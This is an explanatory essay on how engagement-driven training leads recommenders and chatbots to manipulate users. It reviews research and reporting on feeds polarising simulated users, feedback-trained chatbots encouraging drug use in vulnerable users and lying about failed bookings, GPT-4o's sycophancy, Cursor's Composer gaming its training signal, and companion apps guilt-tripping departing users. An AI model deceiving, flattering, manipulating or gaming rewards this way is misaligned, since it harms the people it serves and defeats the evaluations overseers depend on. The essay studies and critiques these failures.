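Russell argues that an algorithm that maximises clicks can change people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that this can work better than learning what they like and giving it to them. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. The algorithm would therefore learn to push users towards the extremes, even though nobody at the company wanted that and the software has no political preferences. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

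A hypothetical example shows how a feed can get more clicks from users with predictable preferences. Suppose one person clicks on 25% of left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts alike, while another clicks on 60% of left-wing posts and 5% of the rest. Averaged over the three kinds, the second person clicks on slightly fewer posts. But a feed that shows each person the posts they are most likely to click on gets 60 clicks per hundred posts from the second and only 25 from the first. Changing the first person's preferences to match the second's would more than double the clicks from that person.

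### What the argument requires

A system could gain by changing people and still never learn to do it. Its training has to credit it for what users do later, after they have changed. In reinforcement learning, the credit for a recommendation is typically

credit = click now + γ × next click + γ² × the click after that + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a post costs 0.3 clicks today because the user dislikes it, but makes the user 2 percentage points more likely to click on each of the next 30 posts. With γ at 1, the system gains 0.6 clicks later and comes out 0.3 ahead. With γ at 0, it records only the loss. A ranker that predicts the response to one post is short-sighted in this way, and YouTube's experiments with planning looked ahead by hours or days.

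Even a system that gets credit for the effects of changing its users must also detect those effects among everything else that influences clicks. Changing someone's politics is slow and uncertain, while matching their existing tastes better increases clicks immediately, so a real system might spend years improving the match before it learned to manipulate users.

In these experiments, researchers build an environment with two ways to raise the score, one innocent and one that changes the environment itself, and see which the system learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, did this with deliberately tiny environments that they call unit tests. They call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. They wanted to know whether short-sightedness reliably hides the incentive to change users.

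### How a short-sighted system can acquire the incentive

In one of their tests, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its own previous choice.

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

On a feed, cooperating would mean showing something that loses clicks today but makes the user more profitable tomorrow. A learner with γ at 0 should always defect, because defecting gives 0.5 more in the current round whatever happened before. It then gets −0.5 every round, while steady cooperation would have given 0. Ordinary short-sighted learners did almost always defect.

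Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still updated itself on immediate reward alone. Learners that happened to cooperate benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so they scored better and the outer loop copied them.

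The incentive also affected behaviour without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, still settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time in three out of five runs with γ at 0. A learner that mostly repeats its last action mostly receives the rewards for cooperating after cooperating (0) or defecting after defecting (−0.5). Its estimate for cooperation can therefore be as high as its estimate for defection, even though switching to defection would always bring more reward in that round.

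Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender, in which showing people a topic increases their interest in it and people who like what they see come back more often. Adding the outer loop made the recommender's predictions more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. These larger changes occurred only with recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. With less accurate ones, interests changed less under the outer loop than under ordinary training. The researchers built the changes in users into the simulation, so the experiment tests only whether the outer loop increases them.

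A platform's A/B tests also form an outer loop if they last long enough for a version to change its users and those users stay in the same group. They only loosely resemble population-based training, which repeatedly copies the winners, because a company compares just a handful of versions. A taste that takes a year to form also won't affect the result of a two-week test.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly its normal level, though it stayed as high as 20% in some cases with small populations. The method did not work well in the news recommender. A platform could do the equivalent by reassigning users to a different version every day, but this would also prevent the company from measuring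 any long-run benefit to them.

### A recommender that polarises its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) ran a small simulation of a recommender with a long horizon and users whose politics it could change. They use "user tampering" to mean a system's manipulation of people's opinions through its recommendations to raise long-term engagement.

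| Part | In the simulation |
|---|---|
| State | The number of left-wing, centrist and right-wing posts shown so far, and how many of each the user clicked |
| Action | Recommend a left-wing, centrist or right-wing post |
| Reward | 1 for a click, otherwise 0 |
| Horizon | 30 recommendations, with γ at 0.999 |
| Hidden from the system | The user's current probability of clicking on each kind of post |

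The simulation had five users, ranging from strong left to strong right. The strong-left user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on each other type of post. Whenever a left-wing user saw a right-wing post, the simulation multiplied their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that averaged more than 1, with the chance capped at 75%. Right-wing users reacted to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists did not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the idea from research on real social media users, which found that seeing a lot of content from the other side can make people more partisan.

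A recommender trained with Q-learning learned a three-stage strategy. With a left-wing user, it mostly recommended centrist and left-wing posts in the first quarter of the interaction, which let it identify the user's politics. In the second quarter it mainly recommended right-wing posts, even though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it recommended left-wing posts, which the user now liked much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whose preferences it could not change, mostly received posts they already liked. The recommender used the same strategy with users who were not part of its training.

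A simplified case, with the polarising factor fixed at 1.1 and the first stage skipped, shows why provoking the strong-left user increases clicks. Thirty left-wing posts get an average of 12 clicks from this user. Seven right-wing posts get only 0.7, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing post from 40% to the 75% limit, so the remaining 23 posts get 17.25. The total is about 18 clicks, or 50% more. With a factor of 1.02, provoking this user would never increase the total, and a good learner would show only left-wing posts. The result therefore depends on how easily the simulated users change, which the experimenters decided.

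An auditor who examined this feed a third of the way through might praise it for including opposing posts. The harm comes from those posts, so a test for rabbit holes would miss it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the recommender with a crude rule that recommends at random for ten posts and then sticks to whichever source has earned the most clicks per post. The rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying, because the recommender learned to tamper even though another policy would have done about as well. But about a third of the rule's random posts come from the other side, so it also polarises people, though by accident. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that a recommender that didn't polarise people would have earned as much.

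Their most useful contribution may be a definition of user tampering. It compares the policy a system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later tastes. If the two ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the system exploits user tampering. In a simulation, a researcher can produce the second policy by deleting the polarisation rule and training again. The definition also covers benign influence, such as a music service that plays a few odd records to cultivate a taste for jazz.

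### Comparing users with who they would have been

Someone has to decide which preference changes are acceptable in order to distinguish a new taste for jazz from polarisation. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a cautious way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They treat two sets of tastes as safe reference points: the ones a user started with, and the ones the user would have developed with a feed of random items. They then estimate how much the recommended items would be worth to someone with those tastes.

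In the simulation, users drift towards tastes that the feed makes convenient, and at certain points their choices become less random. A recommender can get more engagement from users who have reached one of these points, as Russell assumes in his argument. The table gives average totals for three recommenders.

| Value of the recommended items, judged by | Short-sighted | Planning | Planning with penalty |
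|---|---|---|---|
| The tastes users ended up with along the way | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Their original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The tastes they would have had with a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The planning recommender gets the highest engagement and shifts nearly all users toward the same tastes. The content it shows them has slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The third recommender also plans ahead, but its objective includes the measures in the two lower rows, so it is penalised for satisfying only the tastes it has created.

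Carroll and colleagues say the penalty reduces engagement only slightly. Engagement is 8% lower than with the short-sighted system but 30% lower than with the unpenalised planner, which is a large loss for any company that depends on engagement.

The short-sighted recommender also changes users' tastes, though less, and its choices score only about a third as high when measured by users' original tastes as they do on engagement. A system can change its users without any incentive to, because whatever it shows them has some effect.

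A platform can't look up its users' true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether it could estimate them from records. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of what users saw and chose, then used it to predict how tastes would change under recommenders not yet deployed. The model overestimated the unpenalised planner's total on the three measures, predicting 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33, but it still ranked the penalised planner well ahead. A company could use such estimates to flag a recommender before launch.

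Carroll and colleagues admit that their reference points are crude. Using people's original tastes as the standard penalises a feed for everything they learn to love, and few people would call the effect of a random feed natural development. The researchers also chose the setting so that a planning system would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

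### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

A chatbot writes its own text and can adapt every sentence to the person reading it, while a recommender can only choose among existing items. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of paid annotators' judgements.

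They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the replies with the best ratings and away from the worst, then repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
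|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something self-destructive, such as taking drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about trying something harmful | The user going ahead and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

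Most people wouldn't rate a therapist highly for encouraging their drug habit, so Williams and colleagues repeated the first experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users' drug habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

A small minority is enough because the chatbot gets the most reward by treating them differently. If 20 of 1,000 users reward harmful encouragement and the rest reward sensible advice, the chatbot gets 980 good ratings by giving everyone sensible advice, 20 by encouraging everyone, and all 1,000 by telling the two groups apart. This gives it an incentive to learn the difference, even though the extra reward is tiny. Vulnerable users were fairly easy to recognise in this experiment because the chatbot received a description of each user, and theirs made them seem gullible or dependent. The result also held when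 the descriptions did not call them gullible.

Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with people at the expense of the truth or their interests, did not catch this. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from making them ("are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"), which is harder to detect.

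This differs from Russell's mechanism because the conversations lasted one or two exchanges, and in most of the tasks the chatbot exploited weaknesses that users already had. Only the task with undecided users rewarded it for changing what someone did and then getting better ratings, and Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. When they trained over as many as ten steps, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, though the training was too unstable to support a firm conclusion.

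### What happened with real users

Williams and colleagues did not experiment on real users, partly because doing so would be hard to justify ethically. Their paper appeared a few months before OpenAI released and withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) have since reported a live experiment at Meta, whose assistant lets people mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction.

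Users give a heart to about one chatbot reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a proxy for return visits because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained a model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart, then trained chatbots to raise that prediction alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, giving the prediction a small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and tripling the weight raised it by 28%. If the starting rate was one in a thousand, the larger gain amounts to about three extra hearts per 10,000 replies.

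Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both versions. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When the training was too strong, the chatbot began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often use hearts to close a conversation. The prediction model also sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores, since few people send a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request.

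This is much milder than encouraging drug use. It confirms that systems trained on real approval learn to get approval without serving people better, but not that they learn to identify vulnerable people. The overall rate of hearts couldn't reveal that, because it would go up if 2% of users were getting worse advice and liked it.

Training on real users can also teach a model tricks that don't depend on anyone's psychology. Cursor, which trains its coding model Composer on signals from users, originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor found both problems and changed the training.

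A system can manipulate people without such training if someone gives it the wrong goal. *CogManip* (2026) tested this by changing the instructions of two existing models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4. When told to prioritise outcomes such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, models tended to turn to emotional control. *CogManip* also suggests that stronger alignment may stop such instructions from leading to effective pressure on the user. A model can try to manipulate people and fail, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures attempts and success separately. Its experiments involved human participants in the US, the UK and India, who made decisions about public policy, finance and health with real stakes.

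### Winning a simulated audience

Facebook's ranking gave publishers and political parties a reason to write nastier posts. Language models now write posts too, and a model trained on the audience's reaction could adapt faster than any party's social media team. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this process for social media posts, sales pitches and election statements.

For social media, each of two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of posts about news articles, under instructions to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, who voted for the post they preferred. El and Zou trained the models to write more like the winners and, in one version of the training, also to predict what the characters thought of each post. GPT-4o then checked new posts against the articles for disinformation. These are the results for that version:

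| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contests won against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Posts with disinformation, before and after | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behaviour, before and after | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

El and Zou's summary reports a 7.5% gain in engagement alongside a 188.6% rise in disinformation. Both figures are correct, but they are for Qwen alone. Llama also became more popular, and its disinformation fell by 29%. Qwen's rise amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred, and a post can count as false because of a small discrepancy. In El and Zou's example, the trained model changed an article's "at least 78" deaths in a bombing to 80.

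El and Zou found that harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm under each training method, so the Llama result is the exception. They interpret the pattern as a trade-off in which models gain popularity by becoming less honest. The sales results fit this poorly. With the simpler training, Qwen's pitches won 50.1% of contests against the untrained model, which is essentially no gain, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. Perhaps this kind of training makes a small model careless with facts whether or not it's winning. A comparison with models trained on randomly chosen posts could show whether the misrepresentation comes from carelessness or from a strategy that works.

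The simulated audience is an obvious weak point. *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, a summary of the work, describes its members as characters from popular films and calls their small number a significant limitation. El and Zou repeated the experiments with audiences defined by demographic profiles, which helps, although a language model still did the voting. They also asked real people to choose between Llama's sales pitches, and people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). That is good evidence that the gain in sales appeal carries over to humans, but the test didn't cover social media posts and can't show that people preferred the pitches because of anything false in them.

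### What would show it in a deployed system

Nearly all of these results come from simulated users, whose responses are determined by the modeller or another language model. If Kasirzadeh and Evans had made their simulated users more moderate after seeing opposing views, provoking them would not have increased the recommender's reward. The simulations are strong evidence that systems trained by ordinary methods will learn to exploit a weakness in users if one exists and exploiting it increases their reward. They do not show how common or how large such weaknesses are in real people.

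There is little direct evidence that deployed recommenders plan to change their users. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe even the evidence for rabbit holes as mixed, partly because almost every study defines its terms differently. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is the best evidence that a feed changed people's opinions, but it did not test whether the ranker planned the change.

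To find out whether a recommender's planning changes its users, a platform could randomly assign some users to one that plans ahead and others to a short-sighted one for months. It would then show both groups the same random selection of items for a week. Because the feeds would be identical, any difference in what the groups clicked on that week would come from the users. The platform could also check whether the users who changed had become more engaged.

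To find out whether the system changed people because doing so increased its reward, the company would need to approximate Kasirzadeh and Evans's counterfactual. It could train another version that gets no credit for effects on later tastes, perhaps with something like context swapping, and compare the two versions' recommendations. The strongest evidence would be the pattern from their simulation, in which the system gives up early clicks only with people whose tastes it can change.

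Two innocent explanations would remain. The first is that a recommender may show people things they dislike to learn their tastes. It should do this less once it has learned them, but the simulated recommender showed left-wing users the most right-wing posts after it had identified them. The second is that people may click on something new because they have just found out that it exists. Someone who starts watching a woodworking channel after seeing it once may have wanted it all along. The company could check this by telling some of the short-sighted group about the channel too.

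## ChatGPT: user approval, return visits and sycophancy

Because a chatbot writes its own replies, training that rewards approval affects what it tells people about their health, their marriage or their business plan. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that training on ratings can produce a chatbot that encourages self-destructive plans. The best-documented case with real users is OpenAI's ChatGPT.

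### How users' ratings entered the training

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, much as X's staff choose the weights in a ranking score.

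The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

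OpenAI did not give the weights or explain what the primary signal measures, so the numbers below are invented. In this example, a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. The total reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and an approval signal.

| Reply | Main signal | Approval signal | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
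| Points out the flaw | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Praises the plan | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The candid reply scores higher as long as approval counts for less than a third of the total. Suppose two changes each add 20 percentage points to the weight of approval. A team that tests them one at a time will find that the candid reply still scores higher both times. When the team then combines them, they add 40 points, which takes approval past a third, and the model praises the plan.

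OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In an earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it within days, but by then their thumbs-up is already in the data.

### Why the tests did not stop the launch

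The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of the company's published principles for its models. Anthropic, a competitor, had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

The A/B test could not fill this gap. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly to get thumbs-up ratings should get more of them whether or not its advice has improved. The thumbs ratings in Netflix's experiment had the same weakness.

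Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to its good metrics and launched the model. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the A/B results look good.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

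Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously, for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that engineers had made many candidate versions and A/B tested a handful. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily.

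A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Their descriptions make the warning sound more specific than OpenAI's account does, which says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The two accounts may describe the same conversations, since excessive praise is partly a matter of tone.

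Restoring the old version did not get rid of sycophancy. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just criticised as too sycophantic. GG was also better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

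### Return visits as a measure of usefulness

OpenAI denied that it was trying to capture attention in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025): "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." The company said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

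A company can want users to return without caring how long they stay, and subscriptions give it a reason to. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee who chats for six hours uses a lot of computing power without paying more, while one who stops returning will probably cancel. But return visits are also a form of engagement, so OpenAI still has an engagement metric, though it isn't time spent.

Return visits are a better metric than minutes spent in one respect, since in Kleinberg and colleagues' model the reflective self decides whether to come back. HH complicates this argument. If the four employees are right, return visits rose with a version so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The test may have been too short to detect users who would have tired of the flattery and left, but the extra visits might also have lasted.

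Sycophancy can defeat the metric in a way that autoplay can't. Users can judge an app well on reflection only if their beliefs about it are roughly right, and a sycophantic chatbot can change those beliefs. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI describes how, over several weeks, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had broken modern cryptography. He repeatedly asked whether this was real, and it assured him that it was. Someone who believes this has an excellent reason to return every day, without any weakness of will. Brooks would probably have said in a survey that he was very satisfied until he learned the truth.

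The metric has also mattered inside OpenAI. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial among colleagues who didn't see why usage mattered. Four employees with access to the company's Slack said that Turley declared a "Code Orange" there in October 2025 and wrote that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

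This is the clearest sign of a trade-off between safety and usage at OpenAI, though it comes from employees and the company has not published the memo. With a target for daily users, a safety change that reduces the number of daily users has to compete with a company goal, as the fix for reshares did at Facebook. OpenAI could still meet the target without bringing back flattery, for example by making ChatGPT better at spreadsheets.

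### People in crisis

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations.

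The withdrawn update, HH, can't have caused most of this harm, because it was ChatGPT's default for only a few days. If sycophancy was the cause, most of the harm came from versions that stayed in use for months. HH is therefore much better evidence of how sycophancy gets into a model than of the harm it does.

The 50 cases also don't show how often ChatGPT makes a crisis worse. It had 800 million weekly users by late 2025, and some of them would have had a breakdown that year whatever software they used. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Another 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed, since most of them may have been in trouble already.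 Mental health professionals told the reporters that the number at risk may be larger than OpenAI suggests, because studies put the share of people prone to delusional thinking at 5% to 15%.

The percentages help explain how an A/B test could miss the problem. A test on 100,000 users would include about 70 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version were disastrous for all 70 but slightly more pleasant for everyone else, the average rating would still go up. Some of the 70 might also rate it highly.

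OpenAI had some warning that people would become attached to chatbots. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on OpenAI's technology, and users wrote that they needed their Replika companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the underlying model then and found it sometimes gave disturbing answers about eating disorders and suicide. She told the reporters that some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Other employees had argued that adults should be free to use such apps, and OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

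### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October 2025 the charity Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had worked with OpenAI on earlier studies also found that GPT-5 responded significantly better in simulated crises. GPT-5 still did poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots.

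These results are encouraging about the most dangerous sycophancy, but less encouraging about emotional reliance. They are also more than a year old, and OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since. A later model may not keep an earlier one's improvements, because every update involves new training and a new mix of rewards.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to shut GPT-4o down, but users protested so strongly that within days Altman agreed to keep it for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose it every day, perhaps 100,000 people. That estimate assumes 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries wrote of hundreds of millions, so the real number may have been several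 times higher. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the chat during a live interview with Altman, and some users tried to rebuild the model at home.

The protests are hard to interpret because people would protest at losing either a valuable companion or a harmful dependence. These users kept choosing GPT-4o over newer models and said clearly that they wanted it, so their behaviour matched their stated preferences, and we would need a good reason to overrule them. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help some isolated or neurodivergent people practise social skills, but also that some users might grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. Asking the same people how they felt six months after losing it would tell us more. Allcott and colleagues similarly measured well-being after people left Facebook.

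OpenAI has responded by letting users pick a personality, such as "friendly", and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is. In October 2025 Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The personality settings are of limited use against flattery, because a model may have learned to supply false praise along with warmth, even when the user asked only for warmth.

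### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps sell the relationship itself, so their makers have a stronger incentive than OpenAI does with ChatGPT to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. In three sets of records, users said goodbye before closing the chatbot in 11% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of the longest ones, so an app can often detect when a user is about to leave.

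De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in six companion apps. After four exchanges it sent a farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. PolyBuzz answered with some form of emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. The average for those five is 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for well-being, never did, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

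The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, and role-playing physical restraint.

To measure the effect, the researchers built their own companion and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes. Each person then sent a farewell and received one of six replies at random. They could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

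| Reply to the farewell | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

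De Freitas and colleagues summarise the effect as up to 14 times more engagement. By the averages in the table, the hook produced nearly 16 times as many messages as a plain goodbye but only six times as much time, a gain of 82 seconds. The relative increases were large because hardly anyone stays after a plain goodbye.

The extra time did not reflect enjoyment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hook made people more curious than a plain goodbye did, but both groups expected about the same enjoyment from continuing. The hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. In 250 conversations where people replied to a manipulative farewell, three quarters of those people repeated that they were leaving. Many were just being polite, but an engagement log would count all of this as continued interest.

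The last column of the table suggests that customers punish crude manipulation but can't be relied on to punish subtler kinds. The hook held people longest without making them any more likely to want to quit, so a company that selected its farewells by engagement and retention would keep the hook and drop the begging. However, the ratings come from people who read a single message from an app they had never used, and users might find the hook more annoying the hundredth time than the first.

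The audit doesn't establish why the apps behave this way. A company may have trained or instructed its characters to delay departures. But many of the characters are fictional, and a model trained on many romances could produce a clingy lover even if it was never rewarded for engagement. Flourish's record shows only that a companion app can let users leave without trying to delay them. Finding the cause would require internal documents, or a comparison of the same app before and after training on engagement. The study also deliberately excluded general assistants such as ChatGPT.

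### What heavy use does, and what it only accompanies

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab began studying emotional attachment to ChatGPT in late 2024, before the sycophantic update. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used software to classify more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The study compared ordinary users of the voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. It also collected 4,076 survey responses.

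Emotional conversations were rare overall. Even among about 6,000 power users, most showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection in almost none of their conversations, while a few showed them in more than half. It is unclear from these records whether ChatGPT drew those few people in or whether they were already lonely. Survey respondents who called ChatGPT a friend showed these signs more often, but the survey covers only people who chose to answer.

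In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. The 981 people who finished reported on their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

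In a trial by Fang and colleagues, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, and reported more problematic use. Newspapers and lawyers often cite this result, but the researchers randomised only the voice and the topic, and participants decided how long to talk. They adjusted for people's condition at the start, which helps, but this doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week that leaves someone lonelier and talking to ChatGPT more.

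The link with socialising is also modest. Phang and colleagues give a correlation of −0.22 between time spent using ChatGPT and the change in contact with others, so time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who were less sociable at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more, which suggests that some of the influence runs from sociability to use.

Random assignment showed that design affects use. People with the engaging voice spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 42% more than the 4.4 minutes for people using text. But they did not end up worse off. Among people with similar usage, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text. This comparison isn't fully randomised, because the voice changed how long people used ChatGPT. A text user who spent ten minutes a day may have differed in other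 ways from a voice user who did the same. Still, the trial doesn't support the view that a more engaging chatbot harms its average user.

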